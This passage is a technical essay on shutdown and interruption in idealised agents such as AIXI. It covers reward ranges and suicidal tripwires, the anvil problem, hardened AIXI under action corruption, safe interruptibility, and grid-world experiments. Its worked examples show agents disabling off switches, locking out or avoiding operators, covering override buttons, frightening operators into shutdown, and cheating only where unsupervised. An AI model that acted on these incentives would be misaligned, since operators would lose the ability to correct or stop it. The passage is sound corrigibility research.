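Death has value 0, and whether that is good or bad for the agent depends on the other rewards available. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ and always has at least one action whose value is not 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7), because some other action is worth more. If the rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action as soon as it has one (Theorem 8), because every other action is worth less than 0. Martin and colleagues describe the second case as a reward range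 from $-1$ to 0, but the proof requires every reward to be strictly below 0, since an agent that could collect 0 forever would be indifferent between living and dying.

The theorems cover only certain and immediate death. An off switch is usually a risk spread over time, so its effect takes a little more calculation. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. At every step there is a chance of 0.1 that the operators shut it down for good, in which case it gets no reward for that step. The agent can disable the switch, which takes one step and costs it that step's reward. If it leaves the switch alone, its value $V$ satisfies

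$$V = 0.9\,(0.8 + 0.9V), \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{0.72}{0.19} \approx 3.79.$$

If the agent disables the switch, it gets no reward now and 0.8 per step forever after, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.8/(1-0.9) = 7.2$, so it disables the switch. It would do so even if this permanently lowered its reward, as long as the new reward was above 0.379 per step, because that is worth more than 0.8 per step with the risk of shutdown.

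If we now subtract 1 from every reward, an ordinary step gives a reward of $-0.2$ and the step spent disabling the switch gives $-1$. Leaving the switch alone has a value of $-0.18/0.19 \approx -0.95$, and disabling it has a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times (-0.2)/(1-0.9) = -2.8$, so the agent leaves it alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy loses the same amount. Here the policies lose different amounts because they differ in how long the agent expects to live, and there are no rewards left to reduce after it dies. With the switch disabled, the agent's future contains 10 discounted steps, so the subtraction lowers the total by 10, while with the switch in place it contains only 4.74, so the subtraction lowers it by 4.74. If the designers instead added an explicit final state whose reward also fell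 from 0 to $-1$, leaving the switch alone would be worth about $-6.21$ and the agent would go back to disabling it.

The agent's third option is to press the switch itself and die at once, for a value of 0. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the designers subtract 0.7.

| Reward per ordinary step | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (nothing subtracted) | 3.79 | 7.2 | 0 |
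| 0.1 (0.7 subtracted) | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $-0.2$ (1 subtracted) | $-0.95$ | $-2.8$ | 0 |

In the middle row, the agent does what an operator would want. It keeps working and neither disables the switch nor presses it. This happens only if the designers subtract between about 0.65 and 0.8, and the right range depends on how good the agent is at its job. If the agent improves and receives a reward of 1 per step before the subtraction, and so 0.3 after it, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.42 and disabling it is worth 2.0, so the agent disables it. The method is therefore not much use as a safeguard, because it fails when the agent becomes more capable than its designers predicted.

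For the case in the bottom row, Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward range as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires need a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever enough agent may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it has a reason to do so instead of making itself more intelligent. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a significant design challenge.

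The agent in the bottom row of the example expects $-0.95$ if it carries on and 0 if it dies now, so it would accept a penalty of up to 0.95 to be switched off. If only the operators can reach the switch, its best way to get them to press it may be to frighten them. So an agent that doesn't resist shutdown may well do harm to bring it about. The result seems useful as a warning to designers, who might otherwise move the reward scale from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$ for convenience and assume that nothing had changed.

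### Why survival makes AIXI feel safe

So far the agent has known its chances of being shut down. AIXI has to learn them, and its evidence is biased because it only observes its own survival. For every risky environment $\mu$ there is a safe version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which scales up the probabilities of the percepts at each step so that they add up to one. Given that the agent survives, each percept has the same probability in both environments, so they differ only in how likely the agent is to survive.

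By Theorem 10, the ratio of AIXI's belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ never rises, and it falls every time the agent survives a step at which it might have died. In the example, where the risk of death is 0.1 per step, each step survived multiplies the ratio by 0.9. If the agent starts with equal belief in the two, the ratio is about 1 to 10 after 22 steps and 1 to 100 after 44. Only the agent's own death could raise the ratio. A manual for the off switch or a warning from the operators wouldn't raise it, because each is equally likely in both environments.

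This can change what the agent does about the switch. Suppose the rewards are the original 0.8 and the agent considers only these two environments, with equal belief in each. Leaving the switch alone is worth 3.79 if the risk is real and 8 if it isn't, which averages 5.89. Disabling it is worth 7.2 either way, so the agent disables it. But suppose the switch is behind a locked door for the first 14 steps and the agent happens to survive them, which has a probability of about 0.23. Its belief in the risky environment then falls below 0.19, which makes leaving the switch alone slightly better than disabling it. When the door opens, the agent leaves the switch alone, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. The agent's operators may be glad of this, but it happens only because the agent wrongly believes the switch is probably safe.

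In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero for any sequence of actions, safe or risky, in a computable environment (Theorems 9 and 11). For an agent that really does face a constant risk of 0.1, the gradual change described by Theorem 10 matters more than the limit, because the agent will almost certainly die long before reaching the limit.

The agent becomes confident only about the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an environment with two actions, one that is always safe and one that means jumping off a cliff to certain death. An agent that never jumps is never at risk, so it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving and still believes that a jump might kill it. It expects to live forever, but to become sure that it is immortal, it would have to take real risks and survive them. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never touched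 its off switch, and has never been at risk from it, keeps its initial belief about how dangerous the switch is.

### The anvil problem

Martin and colleagues assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, so some hypothesis correctly predicts that the cliff is fatal. The anvil problem is the worry that this isn't enough when the agent's own computer is at risk. Imagine an AIXI robot holding an anvil over the cabinet that contains its processor. None of its hypotheses makes its future choices depend on that processor, so it may drop the anvil to learn what happens to the cabinet and destroy itself.

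Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that although some hypotheses could predict that the percepts will stop when the anvil lands, AIXI would give them too little weight. A program that halts needs extra instructions to do so, and nothing in the agent's past favours those instructions over a shorter program that carries on. He compares predicting the end of all percepts to seeing the numbers 6, 4, 2 and predicting that the next one will be "pineapple".

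In the discussion under the dialogue, Cole Wyeth pointed out that a program doesn't need a halt instruction to stop producing percepts, because it can also run forever without printing anything more. AIXI considers such programs. Wyeth agreed that the probability AIXI gives to such an ending eventually approaches zero, but held that in some cases it could still be the most plausible hypothesis. Another reader argued that a program that models the whole room and still predicts percepts after the crash is more complex, because it has to make a special exception for one smashed computer. A third replied that every hypothesis already has to single out that computer, since it has to specify where in the room the agent's percepts come from. The disagreement depends on which program is shorter, and nobody in the discussion could answer that.

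Even an agent that wants to keep its influence over the world might drop the anvil. Bensinger grants that AIXI could learn that its actions achieve less when its motors fail. But it could still expect to act by other means once its body is gone, perhaps by lifting heavier objects telepathically without a clumsy robot arm in the way. He compares this to the belief that brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction of the brain frees it.

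To see how much belief in another route the agent would need, suppose it earns 0.8 per step with no risk of shutdown, so its future is worth 8. It considers three things that could happen after the anvil falls. The percepts might stop, which is worth 0. Nothing might change, which is worth 8. Or the agent might gain new powers and earn the maximum reward of 1 per step, which is worth 10. If it gives the first a probability $q$ and the last a probability $b$, dropping the anvil is worth

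$$10b + 8(1 - b - q) = 8 + 2b - 8q.$$

The agent drops the anvil only if $b > 4q$, meaning it thinks new powers are more than four times as likely as the end of its percepts. If it gives no probability to its percepts ending, it will drop the anvil for any $b$ above zero. An agent that is doing badly has much less to lose from the experiment. If it receives a reward of only 0.2 per step, its future is worth 2, and the condition becomes $b > q/4$.

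The question is whether experience would make $q$ large compared with $b$. One of Bensinger's readers thought it would, because an agent that has watched the world for long enough should have noticed that it achieves more when a certain body is in good working order, and should judge this evidence better than humans do. The reader concluded that the agent ought to fear becoming a disembodied spirit with no influence. Another reader imagined AIXI running on several machines in different cities, sharing their data. Each time someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn from these losses what to expect when the last machine is destroyed.

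This argument deserves some weight, since the pattern requires no concept of self. Bensinger's likely answer is in the dialogue, where Xia points out that an agent that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will predict 2 and then a run of zeros. Bensinger replies that an agent's life before the anvil falls looks nothing like such a tidy series, because punishments have always ended and zeros have always given way to ones.

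A related suggestion is that AIXI might find a large computer whose outputs always match its own and conclude that its actions reach the world only through that computer. Bensinger accepted the scenario, but said that AIXI would treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. The reader answered that AIXI would have reason enough to be careful with a tool on which all its influence depends. That gives AIXI a reason to avoid an anvil, which would destroy the whole tool, but not to avoid changes to the program inside, because AIXI can't detect their effects.

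### Souls, pain and supervision

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. He points out that for most of history people believed in a soul separate from the body, and mostly managed fine. According to Wyeth's account under *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter expects an agent to build a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hands when they write. The model would cover the agent's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

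One objection to the comparison is that people also feel pain. A person who believes in an immortal soul still pulls a hand out of the fire, so the body's safety doesn't depend on that belief. Designers could give AIXI something similar by fitting its robot body with sensors that lower the reward when they detect damage. Without being told what its body is, the agent would receive these signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid whatever set them off.

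People who cannot feel pain offer a test of how well reasoning alone protects a body. A participant in the same debate observed that some of them blind themselves by poking their eyes, die jumping off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on injured feet until they lose a leg to infection. These people have human intelligence and live among others who warn them. If they still destroy their bodies, then humans haven't solved the anvil problem by reasoning alone, and human success is no evidence that AIXI would solve it without pain. Wyeth replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal would not behave like this even without pain sensors, though he thought that including them would be wise. The examples count against the comparison with souls, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that plans far better than a human and cares only about its future reward.

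Because of the result about reward ranges, a pain signal has to lower the reward without making it negative. Suppose the designers represent pain by negative rewards, and the robot suffers damage that it can't repair. If the agent now expects $-0.2$ per step for the rest of its life, being destroyed by an anvil is the better option, because it is worth 0. The signal meant to protect the robot would then give the agent a reason to destroy it. Lowering a reward of 0.8 to 0.1 avoids this, because a damaged agent still expects positive reward if it survives.

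The other protection is supervision early in life. One of Bensinger's readers said his children would have been maimed or killed by now if their parents hadn't watched them. Engineers could likewise keep AIXI away from anvils until it had learned how the world works, partly from the small, safe injuries that Xia recommends. Wyeth has proposed a change to AIXI that would let it learn more from interference with its machine. Some researchers add that any learner may make a fatal mistake before it has learned better, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. They are right about a completely inexperienced agent, but Bensinger's complaint is about a later stage, when a human who has seen other people die can apply the lesson to themselves, while AIXI has to reach the same conclusion less directly.

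### Agents that explore everything

AIXI may stop experimenting, which gives it an advantage here over some other ideal agents. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to keep exploring until they behave optimally. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Both standards are modest, since an agent trapped in a pit with no way out meets them easily when nothing it could do from there would be any better.

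Even so, meeting these standards is enough to ruin the agent. The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Suppose the agent tries a computable plan, such as dropping an anvil on the cabinet, ten times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. In that environment the agent would keep missing out on heaven, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To preserve its guarantee, it has to keep trying every such plan in every kind of situation that recurs.

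If each attempt has at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the agent survives $n$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or eventually stop having recognisable opportunities to do so. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, since a person who couldn't harm themselves even with a pen would have lost many other abilities too. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may continue to have opportunities for destruction, but not regularly.

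They deliberately leave open what counts as destruction. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, as in the death state of Martin and colleagues, or that percepts no longer depend on actions. The theorem also applies to events unrelated to destruction, such as disabling the off switch. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting the chance will eventually disable its switch, even if it has no reason to think that doing so would bring it any reward. This result does not depend on incentives to resist, such as those calculated for the reward of 0.8.

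The result applies to three known agents that explore in different ways, and for these it holds even if there is a heaven. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, set aside periods for the actions they expect to learn the most from.

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the uncertain one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9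 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the safe action, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the value of another attempt is at most about 0.455. It then takes the safe action forever, possibly missing a better reward.

An agent like this can avoid the anvil permanently, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But its caution depends on its prior and on what it has seen, and neither guarantees that it stops exploring before it does something fatal. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. The mentor doesn't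 need to be an expert at the task but must know not to drop the anvil.

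## Learning that one's actions can be overridden

Hutter and Wyeth argued about whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer, until they found that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions differ in what the agent does after an action it would not have chosen. Under one, the agent learns nothing when someone tampers with its actions. Under the other, it learns that its actions can be overridden, which gives it reason to protect its hardware and to avoid the people who override it.

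### Two ways to treat an action the agent did not choose

AIXI's policy assigns an action to every history, including histories the policy would never produce. Suppose AIXI's first action is always 1. What it would do after a first action of 0 doesn't affect its expected reward, so any later actions are equally optimal. Wyeth and Hutter note in passing that the usual constraint on an optimal policy's choices may be ignored after such a history. This is harmless if these histories never occur, but they can occur if electrodes, radiation or an operator can change what the machine does, which Wyeth calls action corruption.

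The usual way to fill the gap is to treat the recorded actions as the agent's own and choose the best continuation. The one-line formula for AIXI already does this, because every program in its sum takes the recorded past actions as input. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who has watched the screen and the buttons while a friend played a video game badly, and who is then handed the controller. AIXI doesn't treat the friend's mistakes as evidence about the rules of the game, so it expects its own moves to work normally.

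The alternative ignores the recorded actions and recomputes, from the percepts alone, what AIXI would have done. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation, and says that he and Hutter invented it together. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties so that it returns exactly one action for each history. The recomputed actions are

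$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

and the hardened agent's policy is

$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}) = a^*_t.$$

The agent first works out what AIXI would do with an empty history. It then adds the first percept it received, works out what AIXI would do next, and continues up to the present. The recorded actions $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ appear on the left of the second equation but don't affect the result. The recomputation multiplies the running time by about $t$. If nearly optimal actions are acceptable, it makes the agent no harder to approximate in principle.

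The two versions differ only if the override changes the agent's own record. If an operator replaces an action after it has left the agent, and the record still contains the original, the recorded and recomputed actions are the same. Both versions then learn about the override as they would any other fact about the environment.

Wyeth compares his recomputation to the "reality check" in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021), designed for environments that can simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in imaginary situations. The agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts normally, and if not, it repeats its first action forever. In the paper's environments, the real agent always passes this check, because only a simulated history can contain an action it would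 not have taken. But if an operator overrode such an agent once and the override entered its history, the agent would repeat its first action forever. Hardened AIXI instead replaces the operator's action with the one it would have taken and continues normally.

Wyeth suspects that people are closer to the hardened version. We hear our own words and see our hands move, but these are percepts. Psychologists have predicted people's decisions before the people knew they had made them, which suggests to Wyeth that we store only the percepts in memory and reconstruct our choices afterwards. He admits this argument is far from rigorous.

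### The equivalence theorem

To prove something about the hardened agent, Wyeth describes the corruption with a function $f$. Write $a_t$ for the action the agent chooses at step $t$ and $a'_t$ for the action the machine executes. Then

$$f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t})$$

is the probability that the machine executes $a'_t$, given the choice $a_t$, the actions executed earlier and the percepts so far. An operator who always replaces a certain action, a fault that strikes at random and a processor that misbehaves when it overheats each have their own $f$.

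The same corruption can be moved into the environment. If $\mu$ is the original environment, let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the agent's chosen actions, changes them according to $f$, and responds as $\mu$ would to the changed actions:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}, a_i, e_{<i}).$$

The sum goes over every sequence of actions the machine might have executed. If programs can compute $\mu$ and $f$, a program can also compute $\mu_f$, so $\mu_f$ is among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI treats it as an ordinary environment in which the machine does not always execute the action AIXI chooses.

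The theorem compares a hardened agent whose actions $f$ corrupts with an ordinary AIXI that nobody touches, acting in $\mu_f$. Every sequence of percepts is exactly as likely for one as for the other. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents have the same expected reward:

$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi},$$

where $f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}$ is the hardened policy after corruption.

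The proof begins with one possible run, in which the machine executes $a'_{1:t}$ and the agent receives $e_{1:t}$. Its probability is the probability that $\mu$ returns those percepts for those executed actions, multiplied at each step by the probability that $f$ turned the agent's choice into the executed action. The hardened agent's choices depend only on its percepts, so it chose $a^*_i$ at step $i$ whatever the machine had executed before. Substituting $a^*_i$ for the choice and summing the run probabilities over all action sequences the machine might have executed gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. An ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ that receives the same percepts also chooses $a^*_{1:t}$, because nothing has interfered with its record. The percepts therefore have the same probability in both cases.

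The proof does not work for the usual version of AIXI. That version's choice at step $i$ can depend on the executed actions in its record, so one cannot replace the choice with $a^*_i$.

Wyeth interprets the hardened agent as dealing optimally with computable corruption, meaning that it does as well as AIXI would if the corruption were part of the environment. It may still do poorly. For example, if $f$ ignores the agent's choices completely, neither agent has any control over its rewards.

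### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Hardened AIXI has the same hypotheses as the usual version, so it can't represent that it runs on a computer either. But it can learn that its choices sometimes fail to produce the usual actions, and what causes this.

Suppose the agent can see its robot arm. Before giving it control of anything powerful, engineers let it study the world while they tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting damage. They warm one part and the arm jerks to the left, or they apply a small current and the arm stops. Each time, the agent recomputes its choice and finds that the arm did something else. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia recommends much the same training. The usual version of AIXI cannot learn that its actions can be overridden if the tampering also changes its record of them, because the record then matches what the arm did.

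Because the tampering follows the laws of physics, an agent that already has a good physical model of the room needs few extra bits to describe how heat or current in that cabinet affects the arm. Environments of the form $\mu_f$ therefore gain weight quickly. The same physics suggests that crushing the cabinet would corrupt every later action, perhaps leaving the agent with a reward of 0 forever. That outcome is as bad for the agent as the end of its percepts, so evidence that crushing the cabinet would cause it makes the agent less willing to drop the anvil. None of this requires the agent to believe that it runs on the machine in the cabinet.

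Wyeth argues that the agent would come to believe that its choices matter when no one interferes, rather than conclude that they never matter because the processor's physics moves the arm in either case. A hypothesis that derives the arm's movements from physics has to predict what the processor will compute, which is very difficult. If its predictions are no better than a coin toss, each untampered choice between two actions halves its weight relative to a hypothesis in which the arm simply follows the agent's choices.

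This part of the argument is informal. The theorem shows that the hardened agent behaves as AIXI would in $\mu_f$, but it doesn't show that AIXI would generalize from warm processors to anvils. Wyeth bases that step on a more general expectation that AIXI will eventually adopt any theory that is easy to describe and useful for prediction. He also assumes that engineers provide some guidance early on and that the machine runs a very good approximation of AIXI.

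A real machine would recompute only approximations of $a^*$, and these would improve with more computing power. After an upgrade, the agent might classify its earlier, worse choices as corrupted. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to acquire more. Wyeth thinks this could happen under some approximation schemes but has not been able to prove it, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way. A reader pointed out that an agent with an approximate model of itself could predict the effects of losing computing power much more easily than the effects of a large upgrade. Wyeth agreed that this might be so and said it was an open question whether such an agent would pursue more computing power.

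Hardened AIXI also learns about its place in the world only from effects on its performance. It may be unable to suspect that it is part of the universe just from noticing that computers exist, though Wyeth isn't certain of this and could think of no case where it would matter in practice. The agent seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, or drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular position. Wyeth is unsure whether that is a practical problem or only a philosophical objection.

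### Two rooms

An example with two rooms shows how much the two versions can differ. In room A, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0, but a technician flips half the agent's actions at random, and the flipped actions go into its record. In room B, every action gives a reward of 0.9 and nobody interferes. The agent starts in room A, and the door between the rooms is locked for the first 20 steps.

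The usual version chooses 1 each time. At the end, its record shows about ten 1s, each followed by a reward of 1, and ten 0s, each followed by a reward of 0. The hypothesis that the reward equals the action predicted every reward correctly. The agent concludes that it earned only 10 because it kept choosing the wrong action, and it expects to earn 1 per step by choosing 1. When the door opens, it therefore stays in room A, where it continues to earn an average of 0.5 per step while still expecting 1.

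The hardened version recomputes its choices and finds that a choice of 1 was sometimes followed by a reward of 0, so the first hypothesis is wrong. If it tries choosing 0 for a while, it is also rewarded half the time. It estimates that room A gives an average reward of 0.5 per step whatever it does, and when the door opens it moves to room B. Over the next 100 steps it earns a total reward of 90, while the usual version earns about 50.

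Wyeth gives a similar example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

The result depends on the share $p$ of actions that the technician flips. Choosing 1 gives an average reward of $1-p$ and choosing 0 gives $p$, so the hardened agent can get the larger of the two in room A. It leaves only if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

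| Share of actions flipped | Usual version expects | Usual version earns in A | Hardened version can earn in A | Hardened version's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays, chooses 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | stays, chooses 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | moves to B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | stays, chooses 0 |

In the last row, the technician flips every action, and the hardened agent chooses the opposite of what it wants. An operator therefore can't control this agent with a predictable override that still depends on the agent's choice, because the agent will learn to compensate. It can't compensate if the operator replaces its actions regardless of what it chooses.

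The usual version of the agent leaves alone Armstrong's button that reverses its program, but the hardened agent may learn to cover it. Suppose an operator presses the button after five of ten steps, the reversed program destroys five objects, and the operator then restores the original program. When the restored agent recomputes its choices, it finds that it would have chosen a 1 at the sixth step, yet the count fell, and that the count kept falling whatever it would have tried next. The rival hypothesis, that the count falls after a press whatever the agent does, now predicts the percepts better than the simpler one. A press like this leaves the agent with no objects instead of ten, so if it expects another press, it would give up several objects to cover the button.

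### Why the same agent avoids its operators

The calculation for the two rooms doesn't depend on why the actions change. Whether a technician or radiation flips half the actions, $f$ is the same, and so is $\mu_f$. We want the robot to leave a room where radiation corrupts its actions, but we may not want it to leave a room because an operator can correct it there. The theorem implies, though it doesn't state, that the change that lets AIXI protect its hardware also gives it a reason to avoid or prevent overrides whenever they lower its reward.

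Instead of leaving room A, the agent may lock the technician out, if it can. It would then earn 1 per step there rather than 0.9 in room B, so over 100 steps the lock is worth up to 10 units of reward. Without room B, the lock would be worth up to 50. The usual version wouldn't give up any reward for the lock, since it already expects to earn 1 per step in room A. If the technician's overrides raised the reward by correcting the agent's mistakes, the hardened agent would seek out the technician and might stop trying to avoid the mistakes itself.

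Experiments with simpler learners show the same trade-off. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four learning algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it has trouble reaching its goal. Two of the algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. The other two disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm either took changes to its actions into account or ignored them, so none did what a designer would want in both worlds.

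A third experiment resembles the choice between the two rooms. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in either it can exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor kept catching it. An algorithm that accounted for future overrides, but not for an override of its current action, moved to the unsupervised simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy that earns the most, found a policy that behaved honestly in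 the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

Langlois and Everitt say that the algorithms that ignore the supervisor are arguably preferable here, although they earn less reward, because their attempts to cheat make the flaw in the reward obvious. The usual version of AIXI has the same advantage, since it keeps attempting an action that the operator keeps replacing, and the operator can see what it is trying to do. This ignorance is a handicap for the agent, however. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same kind of problem with causal graphs, notes that ignoring what one knows about the override will in general be suboptimal.

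Designers may be able to treat different kinds of interference differently. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it had chosen before the whisky changed it. Recomputation gives AIXI this information by recovering its original choice. A designer could therefore build an agent that accepts an operator's overrides as its own actions and recomputes its choices at all other steps. By the reasoning above, this agent would leave the room with radiation but not the room with the technician. The designer would have to mark the operator's overrides reliably, because the agent would learn to avoid any unmarked ones. The engineers' harmless tampering would have to stay unmarked for the agent to learn about anvils from it, but the agent would then also learn that its actions go wrong when engineers have access to its processor.

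## Designing agents that do not learn from interruptions

An agent that accepts an operator's overrides as its own actions has no reason to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) built a theory on this idea in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They assume the designers have already chosen the right reward for the task, and ask how humans can intervene while the agent is learning without teaching it something else.

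Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for it and 0.6 for sorting. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. If we count a whole trip as one step, going outside earns an average of 1 without interventions and 0.5 with them. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort boxes, although the human only wanted to keep it dry.

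Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience can introduce a new bias. Suppose rain soaks the boxes, so a rainy trip would earn only 0.1 if nobody intervened. Carrying is then worth 0.55 on average, which is less than sorting. If the designers delete every rainy trip, the robot learns only from dry ones, values carrying at 1 and goes outside. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes a similar problem in a small decision process, where the designers delete every episode that reaches a certain state.

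### Interruptions as part of the agent

In Orseau and Armstrong's approach, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one but does not alter the agent's experience or reward. Its record looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. The agent keeps receiving percepts throughout, even if the imposed policy is to stand still.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

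- The trigger $I(h_{<t})$ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether to interrupt after the history $h_{<t}$. It might be 1 when the robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a particular signal.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ supplies the replacement actions, such as stepping back from the cliff.
- The bound $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$.

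An operator in the mathematical sense, written $\text{INT}^\theta$, combines these with any policy $\pi$ to make an interruptible policy:

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a_t \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

With $I = 1$ and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the agent obeys the button nine times out of ten. The exceptions are deliberate, because an agent that always had to stop in a certain place would never learn what its own actions do there. The bound $\theta_t$ must rise to 1 over time so that the button becomes reliable in the limit.

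$\theta_t$ and $I$ describe what the agent does once someone has pressed the button, not how likely a human is to press it, so Orseau and Armstrong treat them as part of the agent. The design depends on this choice, because if the environment replaced the actions, the agent could learn to avoid interruptions as it learns to avoid anything else that lowers its reward. Here the replacement happens on the agent's side of the Cartesian boundary, so hypotheses that take actions as inputs do not have to explain it. Hardened AIXI would undo the design by recomputing its past actions and attributing any difference between these and its actual actions to the environment.

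An agent with a built-in stop function must also learn in a way that doesn't make it avoid that function. Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that an agent that understands how being switched off affects its goals will resist by default.

### What safe interruptibility requires

However often operators have interrupted a safely interruptible agent, it should come to act as if they would never do so again. To make this precise, let the interruptible policy $\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)$ generate a history in the true environment $\mu$. At each step, compare how well two policies would do from that point on without further interruptions: the agent's base policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^\mu$. The base policy's shortfall is

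$$V_\mu^{\pi^\mu}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t}).$$

The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which this shortfall tends to zero with probability 1. This definition and its weak version correspond to the strong and weak standards of asymptotic optimality that Cohen and colleagues studied, except that here the interruptions partly determine the history.

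### Why maximising reward under interruptions fails

An example shows how this differs from maximizing reward. The agent starts in state 1 and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step. In state 1, action $a$ earns 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take $b$. Without interruptions, the best policy always takes $a$, which gives a value of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$.

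Now suppose that an interruption takes effect in state 2 with probability $\theta$. An agent that always tries to take $a$ earns 1 immediately, but its chance of earning 1 at the next step is only $1-\theta$. Even if nobody interrupts it after that, its value is at most

$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 2 - \frac{\theta}{2}.$$

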